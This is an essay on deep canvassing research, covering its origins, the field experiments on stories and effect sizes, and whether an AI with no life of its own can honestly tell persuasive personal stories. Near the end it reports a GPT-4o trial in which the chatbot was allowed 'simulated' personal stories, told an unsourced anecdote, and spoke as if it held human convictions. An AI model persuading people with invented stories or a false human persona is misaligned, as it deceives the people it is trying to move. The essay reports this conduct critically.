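# Personal stories in deep canvassing, and whether an AI with no life of its own can use them honestly

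## How deep canvassing works and where the stories come in

Deep canvassing is a method of political persuasion in which a canvasser talks with a voter for about ten minutes or more, listens without judging, and trades personal stories with them. Campaigners have used it mainly in the United States and mainly for progressive causes, such as same-sex marriage, transgender rights, immigration and abortion. The political scientists Broockman and Kalla found in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) that it can reduce prejudice for at least three months.

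The stories a canvasser tells usually come from the canvasser's own life, such as an illness, a hard year, or a relative without papers. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has no such life. It can hold the conversation, and *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants* reports a study in which one did. But any childhood or family it described as its own would be an invented experience, meaning an event that a speaker presents as part of their life but that never happened to them. Whether an AI can use the method honestly depends on what effect the stories have in the conversation, and on whether stories about other people have the same effect.

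### Origins

In November 2008, 52 percent of California voters approved Proposition 8, a ban on same-sex marriage that pollsters had expected to fail. Dave Fleischer, the founder of the Leadership LAB at the Los Angeles LGBT Center, decided to ask people why they had voted for it. "We went into the neighborhoods where we got crushed," he told The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet. His colleague Laura Gardiner told Windy City Times that these conversations began in 2009.

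The early canvasses were crude. Intersections South LA (2009) reported on one in Inglewood that July, whose volunteers had an hour of instruction in a church. Some voters slammed the door, others listened and politely sent the volunteers away, and a few changed their minds. Over thousands of conversations, the Los Angeles team found that none of its ideas about how to persuade people worked. Eventually, telling personal stories and asking voters for theirs seemed to work. The team filmed conversations to study them, and other organisations came to learn the method and applied it to new subjects. Groups in Tennessee, Fresno and Orange County wrote the immigration version in 2018.

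### A conversation, step by step

Scripts differ from one campaign to the next, but the order is much the same. The fullest published procedure is in People's Action Institute's *Building a Bigger We* (2020), which describes a canvass about including undocumented immigrants in public health care. TIRRC's *Deep Canvassing in Tennessee*, by the Tennessee Immigrant and Refugee Rights Coalition, gives a shorter one. Together they run as follows:

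1. The canvasser names the policy and asks the voter to rate their support for it on a scale, usually from 0 to 10.
2. The canvasser asks why that is the right number and what concerns the voter has, and shows neither pleasure nor displeasure at the answers.
3. The canvasser asks whether the voter knows an immigrant, particularly an undocumented one, and what that person's life must be like. The canvasser then tells an immigration story, whether or not the voter had one, and asks if the voter can relate to anything in it.
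4. The canvasser asks about a time when the voter needed help, and offers a similar story of their own to make the voter comfortable.
5. The canvasser connects the stories to the policy and talks through any contradictions in what the voter has said. Only at this stage does the canvasser answer the voter's objections, because an earlier rebuttal might feel like a threat.
6. The canvasser asks for a second rating, and asks whether and why the conversation changed the voter's mind.

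Fleischer, Keating and colleagues explain in *Deep Canvassing Primer* (2016) that canvassers use the wide scale so that people who lean firmly one way can show even slight ambivalence, which a yes-or-no question would hide.

The request for a story of hardship took the most work to get right. According to the Immigration Strategic Messaging Project's *Deep Canvass, Deep Change* (2019), the three regional teams went through 25 versions of the script. They asked voters about fear, refuge, money troubles, second chances and feeling like an outsider before they settled on "When was a time somebody showed you compassion when you really needed it?" Kalla and Broockman (2019), who measured the finished script's effects, report in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* that canvassers also tried asking when voters had shown compassion to someone else, but felt that this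 produced less understanding of what undocumented immigrants go through. The final question prompts what psychologists call analogic perspective-taking, in which the voter understands another person's situation by remembering a similar one of their own.

Strangers are often willing to answer such questions. In the immigration experiment, 77 percent of the voters canvassers reached for the full conversation told a personal story, and the conversations averaged 11 minutes.

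A conversation in rural Michigan shows how these steps work. Caitlin Homrich-Knieling, who coordinated a canvass there in 2019, describes her first conversation in Commons Library's *Deep Canvassing to Shift Hearts, Mind and Votes*. A man named Ned, who lived in a trailer park, rated his support for a higher minimum wage 10 out of 10, but he vehemently opposed it if it covered undocumented immigrants. The canvassers asked whether the minimum wage had ever affected his own life. As he answered, he realized that he did know an undocumented immigrant, his father. His father had worked hard from childhood to give the family a good life, and Ned felt that he had squandered it through addiction and homelessness. The canvassers asked how long he had been sober and congratulated him. They then said that immigrants, a lot like Ned and his father, are trying to do their best for their families and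 face tough decisions. When they asked the original question again, with undocumented immigrants included, Ned answered 10 out of 10.

This is an organiser's recollection of a conversation that moved her to tears, so it is a poor guide to the average doorstep conversation. It does show that the story can come from the voter. In her account, Ned told the only life story, and the canvassers contributed questions, sympathy and one comparison.

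### Telling and eliciting

Kalla and Broockman call the central strategy the non-judgmental exchange of narratives. Their definition covers "providing to or eliciting from" a voter stories about relevant personal experiences. A canvasser can therefore do either, and the two tasks require very different things.

Asking voters for their stories doesn't require having a story of one's own. The training material from Michigan lists the follow-up questions: who was there, how old were you, what happened, how did that feel, and why did it feel that way? To ask them well, a canvasser has to listen to the last answer and notice the detail worth pursuing, such as a daughter the voter mentions in passing. An LLM can do that without pretending to be anyone.

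Telling personal stories is harder for an AI. Melanie Mitchell, who canvassed on abortion in North Carolina in 2024, told voters that she had become pregnant at 19 and fallen badly ill. Doctors said it was her or the baby, and she chose an abortion. This is a first-hand story, a true account of something that happened to the speaker. Several voters told her they had not known that a case like hers would count as an abortion, so the story also informed them. An AI could pass on the same information, but it could not truthfully say that the events had happened to it.

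People who have worked on the method disagree about whether voters are persuaded more by the canvasser's story or by describing their own experiences. Fleischer and colleagues, a group that at the time included both Broockman and Kalla, called it "a common misconception" that the canvasser's story is the main ingredient, and wrote that its primary purpose is to build rapport and help voters describe their own experiences. Eden Mayle, a field manager at the Leadership LAB, similarly says in LGBT News Now that canvassers tell stories about people they love to give voters room to reflect, and that the voters change their own minds. Fleischer bases his view on follow-up calls made six to nine months after the filmed conversations. Voters remembered that the canvassers had been nice and what they themselves had said, but "they didn't remember my story," he told The Assembly.

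Kalla has since moved to nearly the opposite view. "The most important story is the canvassers', their personal story," he told the same outlet in 2024, citing his and Broockman's more recent experiments. Fleischer's calls don't prove Kalla wrong, since a person can forget a story and keep the opinion it led to. An AI that only asks questions gives up little if Fleischer is right, but if Kalla is right, it gives up the most important part unless it can tell someone else's story. Kalla went on to say that it doesn't matter who the canvasser is, so long as the story is really good, which leaves open the possibility that someone else's story would work.

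### Whose story a canvasser may tell

The immigration script did not require canvassers to be immigrants. Those who were could speak about themselves, and the others told a story about an immigrant they knew, such as a friend or relative. This second kind is a relayed story, a true account of something that happened to another identifiable person, told as that person's story. The teams that wrote the script concluded that allies can be as persuasive as people directly affected by immigration policy, and Kalla and Broockman also found an effect for both groups of canvassers.

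So human canvassers already rely partly on second-hand material, which makes the difference between them and an honest AI smaller, but two features of the scripts preserve some of it. First, the Immigration Strategic Messaging Project found that allies did best when they described both the consequences for someone they cared about and how they themselves had felt watching, so the feelings in the story are first-hand even though the events happened to someone else. Second, the permission to use another person's story applies to the immigration story in step 3, whereas in step 4 the canvasser offers a hardship of their own. Kalla and Broockman report that canvassers were trained to concentrate on that later exchange about compassion.

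A variant from their work on transgender rights comes closer to an AI's position. Canvassers played a video on a phone instead of telling a story of their own or asking for the voter's. In it, a transgender woman described how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's restroom until other customers intervened. The canvassers then discussed the video with the voter, and this version also shifted attitudes. Neither the canvasser nor the voter had lived the events or knew the woman, but she told the story herself, on camera.

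### How researchers express the size of an effect

Studies of persuasion use different questionnaires, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the effect size *d*. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

*d* = (average with the conversation − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

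Suppose attitudes are scored from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25. Kalla and Broockman measured a *d* of 0.08 for the full immigration conversation, which would be a shift of two points on this scale. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen voter from the canvassed group would be more favourable than one from the comparison group about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

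That effect is small, but it can matter in a close vote. On the policy questions alone, *d* was 0.09. On average, voters in the comparison group strongly supported 29 percent of the pro-immigrant policies, compared with 33 percent in the canvassed group. These figures include everyone who came to the door and gave their name, even those who then declined to talk. Among people who entered the conversation, the estimated overall effect was 0.12.

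### Why the stories might persuade

Kalla and Broockman start from the idea that people resist persuasion to protect their self-image, because changing their minds would mean admitting an error and perhaps feeling manipulated. They propose that stories and non-judgmental listening each avoid this resistance, though they say their experiments cannot isolate a particular mechanism.

One proposed mechanism is absorption. A listener caught up in a story is less critical, and a story offers less to rebut than an argument does. A voter who hears that immigrants are only a small share of the population, for example, can answer that they will still compete for jobs. Absorption does not seem to require a teller who lived the events, or even real events. *Stories in Action* (Walsh, Vaida and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that complete fictions can shape how people see the world. One example is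 Brazilian soap operas, which mostly showed women with one child or none. Researchers who compared areas by when the broadcasts reached them estimated that exposure lowered fertility by about 7 percent. But soap opera viewers know they are watching fiction, while a voter takes a canvasser's story as true. Part of a story's advantage is that it seems less manipulative than an argument, and a voter who came to suspect that the story was made up might stop trusting it.

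Listening is supposed to work by lowering defensiveness, since a voter who expects condemnation has less reason to be defensive when the canvasser is curious instead. *The effects of listening on speaker and listener* divides good listening into attention, shown through eye contact and nodding; comprehension, shown through open questions and paraphrase; and positive intention, shown through tone and phrases such as "thank you for sharing this with me". None of this depends on a shared past, and a text-based AI lacks only the bodily signals.

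It is doubtful, however, that good listening adds to persuasion. In *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025), trained canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers separately randomised whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened well. The story changed attitudes, and the change lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and process the conversation more, but the story persuaded just as well without it. This weakens the case for an AI relying on listening alone. But the experiment varied how canvassers listened to people's opinions, which is narrower than drawing out a memory like Ned's.

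Fleischer and colleagues suggest self-persuasion as an explanation. A voter who states an opinion and then describes an experience that points the other way may feel the conflict and resolve it by changing the opinion. This process relies on the voter's experiences, so the questioner does not need any to draw on.

Reciprocal self-disclosure, in which one person says something personal and the other then feels able to do the same, is the mechanism that depends most on a real teller. Organisers give it as the main reason for canvassers to tell stories, and the Michigan training advises canvassers to go first when a voter holds back. Disclosure means revealing something about oneself, at some risk of embarrassment or rejection. A story about a cousin reveals less than a story about one's own abortion, and an AI that relays a stranger's account reveals nothing about itself. The support for this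 mechanism in deep canvassing comes from practitioners' experience, and in some of their own examples the voter discloses first. *How to talk someone out of bigotry* (Resnick, 2020) describes a filmed conversation in which the voter talks about being picked on at work before the canvasser tells her about the discrimination he has faced as a gay man. Ned also spoke about his father without first hearing a canvasser's story, so at least some voters will open up in answer to a good question.

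## Field experiments with human canvassers

An organiser who sees a voter open up after hearing a story can't tell how that voter would have responded without it. In field experiments, researchers randomly assign voters to conversations with or without stories and survey everyone afterwards to measure the difference the stories make. They can also vary who canvasses and whose story the voter hears, to test whether canvassers need to have lived the stories they tell.

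### A fabricated study and the Miami experiment

The first famous study of deep canvassing seemed to show that the canvasser's identity was decisive, but one of its two authors had fabricated much of the data. Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University, published the study in the journal *Science* in December 2014. They reported that canvassers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center had changed voters' minds about same-sex marriage. In an interview for *Fighting Transphobia in 10 Minutes* (Chipman, 2016), Broockman summed up their finding as "It had to be a gay canvasser to change your mind."

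Broockman and Kalla admired the study and had written an article about it. When they tried to follow its procedures for their own experiment, they noticed irregularities in the data and reported them to Green. Scientific American's *How to Shift Anti-Transgender Attitudes* recounts that he withdrew the paper when he learned of the fraud. *Science* retracted it on May 28, 2015. LaCour denied the accusations but, according to PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*, said he lacked proof because the original data no longer existed. The retraction left no evidence on whether canvassing works or whether the canvasser's identity matters.

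Broockman and Kalla ran their planned experiment in Miami that June. The county had recently passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, and SAVE, a South Florida LGBT organisation, feared a backlash. SAVE and the Los Angeles LGBT Center sent 56 canvassers to talk with voters about transgender people.

Broockman and Kalla (2016) measured the effect with a design that they and others have used since. They invited 68,378 registered voters by mail to take an online opinion survey that appeared unrelated to canvassing. They then randomly assigned the 1,825 people who took it to a conversation about transgender people or a placebo conversation about recycling. Many people never come to the door when canvassers knock, so the placebo gave canvassers a reason to visit both groups and allowed the researchers to compare only the people who answered. Across the two groups, 501 people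 came to the door. The researchers sent them further surveys three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later, each with dozens of unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

In the conversation about transgender people, canvassers asked for the voter's views and showed a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked about a time when others had judged the voter negatively for being different, and encouraged the voter to use that experience to understand transgender people's lives. Voters who had this conversation became about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a "feeling thermometer", a common survey scale for attitudes to groups. The difference between the groups of voters was still there after three months. By comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

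The effect on support for the anti-discrimination law was less certain. No effect appeared in the first two surveys. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the placebo group did not know the word "transgender", so they added a definition. Canvassed voters' support for the law was then 0.36 points higher than the placebo group's on a scale from −3 to +3. They next showed everyone an attack ad from another city's campaign. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them was still 0.40 points immediately afterwards and 0.30 at three months. These last two gaps are statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which is used to detect an effect in one direction and is easier to pass than a two-tailed test.

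Unlike LaCour, Broockman and Kalla found that the canvasser's identity made little difference. Fifteen canvassers were transgender and told voters so, and 41 were not transgender. The researchers randomly assigned neighbourhoods to one kind of canvasser or the other, and both kinds reduced prejudice. Broockman told Chipman his best guess was that there was a small difference, "but not much", and that experience seemed to matter more. The experiment had only about 500 voters, divided between two conversations and two kinds of canvasser, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for the transgender canvassers.

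The Miami results also don't show how much the stories contributed, because the conversation combined a definition, a video, a request for the voter's memories, and stories about transgender people. At the time, Broockman gave most of the credit to the voter's own reflection. "The canvasser does very little talking," he told Scientific American, and he compared the canvasser to a therapist. But the experiment could not confirm this, and he and Kalla later acknowledged that even the basic information about who transgender people are might have produced the change. To find out, they had to test the conversation with part of it removed.

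### Removing the stories

They did this in the first of three experiments that Kalla and Broockman published together in 2020. The three involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. The first, the immigration canvass, took place in Tennessee, Fresno and Orange County between August and October 2018, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants heading for the border. The researchers randomly divided 7,870 survey respondents into three equal groups, and canvassers reached 2,374 of them at the door.

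One group received the full conversation, with its two exchanges of stories, one about immigrants and one about compassion. With the second group, canvassers left out both exchanges but still asked for the voter's view, corrected misconceptions and argued for more inclusive policies, much as in an ordinary political canvass. The third group received a placebo conversation of about a minute on an unrelated subject, such as housing or gun violence.

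The short version had no detectable effect. It shifted attitudes by *d* = 0.02 compared with the placebo, while the full conversation shifted them by 0.08. A direct comparison of the two puts the stories' contribution at 0.06, or about three-quarters of the total. That estimate is imprecise, with the published statistics implying a 95 percent range of roughly 0.01 to 0.11 on the policy questions. The stories almost certainly added something, but their contribution might be tiny or might exceed the full conversation's measured effect.

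The effect of the full conversation lasted. On policy it was 0.11 after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 in the final survey, which the average voter completed about four and a half months after the conversation. On prejudice it was 0.07, 0.07 and 0.05, with the last just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap between the full and short versions was less steady. It was too small to distinguish from zero on either measure after a month, and was clear only for policy in the final survey.

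Human canvassers lost most or all of the effect when they used the short version of the script, which cut every story but kept the polite questions, the corrections and the arguments. A designer worried about an AI canvasser inventing experiences might make the same cut, and would risk losing the effect too.

However, the experiment can't show whether the canvassers' stories or the voters' produced the effect. In the full version, canvassers told stories and asked voters for theirs, and in the short version they did neither. The results would look the same if either side's stories produced all of the effect. The Immigration Strategic Messaging Project, which worked with the groups that ran the canvass, credited the effect to canvassers and voters opening up to each other, which is consistent with the results but not established by them.

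Removing the stories also shortened the average conversation from 11 minutes to five, so the extra time and attention might explain some of the effect. Kalla and Broockman considered this objection. They could have filled the time with more arguments, but a weak result might then have meant only that those arguments were poor. They also note that in their second experiment, the longer of two conversations did no better.

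### A stranger's story, and a conversation by phone

The second experiment, run in 2016 in Atlanta, Cleveland, Jacksonville and Scottsdale, again addressed prejudice against transgender people. It compared two versions of the conversation with a placebo conversation about banning plastic bags. In both versions, canvassers played the transgender woman's video about the restaurant restroom. In one, they also told their own stories and asked voters about transgender people they knew and times the voters themselves had been treated differently. In the other, they only showed the video and discussed it, without judging what the voter said.

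Canvassers mostly followed the instructions. According to their records, voters told a personal story in 69 percent of the conversations that called for it, and canvassers did so in 85 percent. In the video-only version, the figures were 12 and 19 percent. That version was shorter, averaging 7.7 minutes compared with 10.5.

Both versions shifted attitudes by the same amount, *d* = 0.08. The effect on support for inclusive policies was 0.07 in each, and the effect on prejudice was 0.08 with the participants' stories and 0.09 without them. The researchers showed everyone an opposing advertisement halfway through the follow-up surveys, and the effects were much the same on the questions after it. Kalla and Broockman conclude that voters do not have to recall a parallel experience of their own to change their minds. This counts against the explanation they favoured in 2016.

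The participants' stories might still add a good deal to a video, and this experiment would probably not have detected it. The researchers caution that they could not rule out meaningful differences between the two versions. The published figures for prejudice imply a standard error of a little over 0.02 for each version's effect. The comparison between the versions should be about as precise, since the groups were similar in size. It would then be compatible with an advantage of up to about 0.04 for either version, which is half of the effect.

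In the third experiment, canvassers telephoned people in the same four areas whom they had not managed to speak to in person. They reached 2,637 people, again using a placebo call for comparison. Since they could not show a video, they relied on their own stories and the voters'. The overall effect was 0.04, half as large as in the door-to-door conversations.

Much of that drop probably comes from people ending the call. The researchers report a second figure for each experiment, which estimates the effect on the people who got at least as far as giving their first rating of the policy:

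effect on those who talked = effect on everyone reached ÷ share who talked

This gives 0.08 by phone, compared with 0.10 for the two conversations at the door. Among people willing to talk, then, phone conversations worked almost as well as those at the door. The table below lists every version, with Miami for comparison.

| Conversation | Whose story the voter heard, and how | Did canvassers ask for the voter's stories? | *d*, everyone reached | *d*, those who talked |
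|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, 2015 | Canvasser's in person, plus a video | Yes | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Immigration, full | Canvasser's in person, about themselves or an immigrant they knew | Yes | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Immigration, short | None | No | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Transgender people, full | Canvasser's in person, plus a stranger's on video | Yes | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, video only | A stranger's on video | No | 0.08 | 0.10 |
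| Transgender people, phone | Canvasser's by phone | Yes | 0.04 | 0.08 |

None of the experiments in the table tested a conversation in which the canvasser asked for the voter's story and the voter heard no one else's. On Fleischer's view, this is the kind of conversation an AI should have, since it requires good questions but no life story. These results provide almost no evidence of how well it would work.

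The Miami canvass had about twice the effect of any later version. Kalla and Broockman think experience explains the difference. An organisation that had been doing this for years helped with the Miami canvass, while none of the seven groups in the later experiments had tried it before. For that reason, Kalla and Broockman had predicted a smaller effect before they ran the second and third experiments.

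### Hearing the story without being asked for one

The video result suggested that hearing about someone else's life might be enough. Kalla and Broockman (2023) tested this more directly in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, which distinguishes three strategies that earlier canvasses had combined. In perspective-getting, voters hear what a member of another group has been through. In analogic perspective-taking, they recall a similar experience of their own. Vicarious perspective-giving appears to mean that voters tell another person's story on that person's behalf, as they do when a canvasser asks them about an immigrant they know.

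The researchers ran three field experiments on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants, randomly varying which strategies canvassers used. Canvassers went door to door in the first two and telephoned in the third. The effect was no smaller when canvassers did not ask voters for their own experiences or for stories about people they knew. Conversations that used perspective-getting as their only narrative strategy still changed attitudes durably.

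One of the trials behind this result seems to be the canvass that the People's Action Institute organised in rural Michigan, North Carolina and Pennsylvania in 2019. Kalla and Broockman designed the experiment, and the institute's account of it shows what the canvassers left out. It had three groups:

- In the full conversation, canvasser and voter each told a story about an immigrant they knew. Each also told one about a time when they had needed care or support, often an experience of paying for healthcare.
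- In the reduced conversation, they exchanged only the stories about immigrants. Canvassers skipped the request for a story of hardship and did not offer their own.
- In the placebo conversation, they talked about an unrelated issue, such as the minimum wage.

Canvassers reached 2,838 voters, and about 1,700 answered each follow-up survey at one week, seven weeks and five months. Both forms of the conversation had large and lasting effects. Together, they produced around eight new supporters of including undocumented immigrants in public healthcare for every 100 conversations, and five of letting them receive food stamps, which the canvassers had not brought up.

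This trial removed the exchange about compassion and hardship, which canvassers in the 2018 experiment had learned to concentrate on and in which the canvasser's story has to be first-hand. The immigration story remained, but most canvassers could not have told it about themselves, since people who identified as immigrants conducted only 16 percent of the conversations. The reduced version still asked voters about immigrants they knew, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hearing a story.

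Kalla and Broockman added a survey experiment that involved no conversation. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (Blackwell, Ma and Opacic, 2024) describes how participants saw a picture of a transgender person or an undocumented immigrant and did an exercise that matched one of the strategies. For perspective-getting, they read a story about that person and summarised it. This too reduced prejudice, although participants read the story on a screen, with nobody present claiming to have lived it. It is the closest of these experiments to what a chatbot can do, but the evidence that effects last for months comes from the canvasses.

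To explain why perspective-getting works, Kalla and Broockman also used the survey experiment to measure how participants explained other people's behaviour, how uniform they thought the group was, how much empathy they felt, and how far they saw the group as overlapping with themselves. The story improved these measures on average, and the researchers concluded that it had activated several mechanisms that reduce prejudice.

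Blackwell and colleagues argue that a test of this kind cannot establish a mechanism. Take empathy as the example. Let *Y* be a voter's attitude, and let *M*(1) and *M*(0) be the empathy that the voter would feel with and without the story. The part of the effect that passes through empathy is

*δ* = average of [*Y*(story, *M*(1)) − *Y*(story, *M*(0))]

Nobody can observe the second term, which is the attitude a person would have if they heard the story but had only as much empathy as if they had not. The survey experiment measures the average of *M*(1) − *M*(0), the change in empathy, and this can be positive when *δ* is zero. Suppose that a story makes 40 people in 100 more empathetic without changing their views, and makes 20 others less prejudiced by correcting a false belief. Average empathy rises and average prejudice falls, but the rise in empathy causes none of the fall in prejudice.

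An average effect of zero can also mislead, because a story might raise empathy in some people and lower it in others. Researchers can use such a result to rule out a mechanism only if they assume that the story never moves people in opposite directions. Blackwell and colleagues looked at 161 recent political science articles that tested a mechanism and found that roughly 40 percent relied on this approach.

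Their objection doesn't undermine the main result, since random assignment is enough to show that the story reduced prejudice. But an AI may lose part of the effect if stories work by creating a bond with the person who tells them. It should make little difference who passes them on if they work by conveying what happens to people. We can't tell from this evidence which explanation is right.

### A teller who did not live the story

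Across these experiments, canvassers persuaded people with stories about events they had not lived through. In the 2018 immigration canvass, the effect was 0.12 when the canvasser was an immigrant and 0.08 when the canvasser was not. That gap could easily be chance, because the estimate for immigrant canvassers has a standard error of about 0.05, so it doesn't show that an AI would lose a third of the effect by telling someone else's story. In the second experiment, on transgender people, the conversations worked whether or not the canvasser was transgender. Kalla and Broockman conclude that brief contact with a member of the group is unlikely to explain any of their results.

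Comparing immigrant canvassers with other canvassers doesn't cleanly separate first-hand stories from relayed ones. A canvasser who isn't an immigrant may still talk about a parent or a close friend and, as the teams that wrote the script noticed, may describe how it felt to watch what that person went through. An AI has no friends to talk about. The video-only conversation also removed this advantage, because the woman on the screen was a stranger to the canvasser, and the effect was just as large.

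The experiments give fairly good support for relaying someone else's story. A canvasser can introduce a true account from someone they have never met, discuss it with the voter, and expect about the same effect as from telling their own story. The support for an AI doing the same is more limited. The woman in the video told her own story with her own face and voice, and an AI paraphrasing her would have neither. The person holding the phone was a human volunteer who had come to the voter's door, which may have shown that the subject mattered to someone. The written story in the survey experiment had no such volunteer behind it, but its readers had agreed to take a survey and were asked to read and summarise the story, whereas a voter in a conversation can stop paying attention.

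The results do not support inventing a story. Canvassers told voters about real people, and the researchers did not compare true stories with false ones or test how voters react to learning that a story was made up. They also did not test composite stories, which combine several people's real accounts. They did show that a canvasser does not need a first-hand story, which removes the most obvious practical reason for an AI to make one up.

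In 2016 Broockman told Chipman that what happened in the voter's mind mattered most, and that the result was unlikely to depend on the canvasser's message. On that view, an AI would only need to ask good questions. By 2023 he and Kalla had evidence that the method could work without the questions, provided that the voter heard about someone's experience. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues' 2025 experiment on listening also supports this, since the story in it persuaded people whether or not the canvasser listened well. An AI that asks and listens but has no stories to pass on would rely on the part of the method with weaker evidence.

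### Small effects, faded effects and failures

All these effects are small. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many psychologists would call an effect of 0.08 small. A campaign would need very many conversations to move public opinion or an election. In the 2018 experiment, the full conversation raised the share of pro-immigrant policies that voters supported at all by 2.2 percentage points. At that rate, canvassers have to bring about 45 people to the door for each new supporter of a typical policy. The researchers respond that most other door-to-door persuasion has no measurable effect, so campaigns have few better options.

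When the total effect is this small, it is hard to measure how much any one part contributes. An experiment large enough to show that a conversation works may be far too small to show that leaving out the canvasser's own story reduces the effect by a quarter. A finding of "no significant difference" between two versions is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, and most of these studies' conclusions about whether it matters whose story is told rest on such findings.

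The people in the experiments were also unusual in having answered a letter inviting them to take surveys. In the 2018 canvass, fewer than 4 percent of the 217,600 people invited did so, and those who stayed to the end were somewhat older, whiter and more politically active than the rest. Weighting the results to correct for this usually made the effects slightly larger, so the bias probably doesn't exaggerate the method's effectiveness, though weights can correct only for differences that researchers have measured.

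The effects do not always last. In *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025), researchers at UCLA tested the method on jails and policing. Half of the treatment conversations discussed racism against Black people in the criminal legal system, and the other half did not mention race. A week later, both versions had increased support for reducing the number of people in jail and for related policies. The effects held up poorly after participants saw an opposing message, and little of them remained after six months. The effects in the Miami and 2016 experiments had survived an opposing advertisement, so durability seems to depend on the subject, the script or the canvassers as well as the method.

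Abortion has been an even harder subject. Around the time of the Miami study, Broockman and Kalla ran a similar experiment on abortion and found no effect. Broockman mentioned this result to Chipman as a reason not to treat the method as a "silver bullet", and he and Kalla later cited it as a sign that some stories will fail on some subjects. Melanie Mitchell's story visibly informed some of the voters who heard it, but a moving story and a receptive listener do not guarantee that a canvass changes opinion on average.

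A later canvass on abortion did better with a different technique. Fifty-two canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England spoke with 1,034 voters, listened for the moral values each one expressed, then made their case in terms of those values. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* reports large effects on voters' interest in taking action and some evidence of a change in their policy views. The technique was distinctive in its attention to what the voter cared about, which an AI could attempt without claiming a past. But most of the benefit was in motivating people to act, which is different from reducing prejudice.

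More recent work supports perspective-getting but shows limits to what it can do. In *When Hearts Meet Minds*, Adida, Lo and colleagues ran three studies of attitudes to refugees with nearly 15,000 Americans over three years. They compared perspective-getting with correcting misconceptions and found that the two affect different outcomes, so a story is not a general replacement for information. They also warn that appeals to empathy may reproduce the biases they are supposed to reduce. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) modelled a social media replication on the canvass on transgender prejudice, with a chatbot in place of the canvasser.

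## Experiments in which an AI does the canvassing

The chatbot that Offer-Westort and colleagues used had no life story to tell. The researchers wrote its messages in advance, based on scripts that allies of transgender people had used in the original canvass. When a participant typed a reply, the software identified the topic and sent relevant information or an account of someone else's experience. It also encouraged perspective-taking, in which people imagine themselves in another person's position.

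The trial ran on Facebook Messenger in spring 2023 and collected more than 5,000 survey responses, according to *Response Adaptive Experiments*, the University of Chicago's account of the project. Participants knew they were talking to an automated chatbot. Because the messages were fixed, the researchers could check every story before anyone read it, which they could not do with an LLM that writes its replies during the conversation. But they call the stories "third-person experiences", which leaves it unclear whether each one happened to a real person.

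The chatbot appeared to improve attitudes, and the effects were statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and reweighted the sample. However, more participants dropped out of one group than the other, and when the researchers calculated how much this could matter, they could not rule out an effect of zero.

### What dropout can do to a result

Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start of an experiment. If the chatbot then annoys the most prejudiced people and they close the window, the people left in its group will be less prejudiced on average than those in the comparison group, even if the chatbot changed nobody's mind.

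Researchers can't know what the missing people would have answered, but they can calculate a best and a worst case. A common method, which the economist David Lee devised, compares the shares of each group that finish the survey. Suppose 100 people start in each group, and 95 finish in the comparison group but only 76 in the chatbot group. The comparison group then has 19 extra finishers, who stand for the kind of person the chatbot would have driven away. They make up a fifth of that group's finishers:

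share to remove = (comparison group's finishing rate − chatbot group's finishing rate) ÷ comparison group's finishing rate

Nobody knows which 19 people they are, so the researchers calculate the effect twice. Removing the 19 people with the most hostile answers makes the comparison group look friendlier and the chatbot's effect smaller, which gives the lower bound. Removing the 19 friendliest gives the upper bound. The method assumes that the chatbot drives some people away but does not keep anyone who would otherwise have left.

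If the range between the bounds includes zero, dropout alone could explain the result. The chatbot may still have had an effect, since the lower bound describes an extreme case in which all the extra finishers were the most hostile people in their group. In Offer-Westort and colleagues' trial, the case for an effect therefore depends on whether their statistical adjustments captured how the people who left differed from those who stayed.

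### Moral arguments with simulated stories

*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on transgender rights that had the same problem, in enough detail to show how serious it was. In November 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 2,877 American adults to chat with GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, or to go straight to the final questions. Everyone had already filled in a questionnaire about how much they valued care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to argue for transgender rights in terms of each participant's values, over about six exchanges. For someone who cared about fairness, it might point to unequal legal protection, and for someone who respected authority, to the guidelines of medical associations.

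The trial was mainly a test of these arguments, but the instructions also called for stories. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of AI-Powered Personalized Persuasion on Support for Transgender Rights*, a poster by Bosley, Crabtree and colleagues, lists "Use evidence and personal stories" among the chatbot's guiding principles. The final instructions followed the order of a deep canvass, and one step was to build understanding through shared values or "personal stories (simulated)". This wording let the model make up stories and did not clearly rule out stories about itself.

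In one published excerpt, a participant wrote that they would support transgender rights only if they personally knew someone transgender. The chatbot replied that many families had been through this and offered to share what they had learned. When the participant agreed, it mentioned a mother who had grown closer to her transgender son as she saw his courage. It gave no name, place or source. The mother may resemble people in GPT-4o's training data, or she may be based on no one in particular, and the participant could not find out which.

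In another conversation, which the researchers published in full, the chatbot told no story. It asked whether the participant knew any transgender people. The participant knew a few and had been uncomfortable with them at first, but now felt at ease. The chatbot praised the change and moved on to fairness, whereas a trained canvasser would probably have asked how the change happened. Later the chatbot referred to "those of us who believe in compassion and fairness", which presents the speaker as a person with moral convictions, though it doesn't invent an experience.

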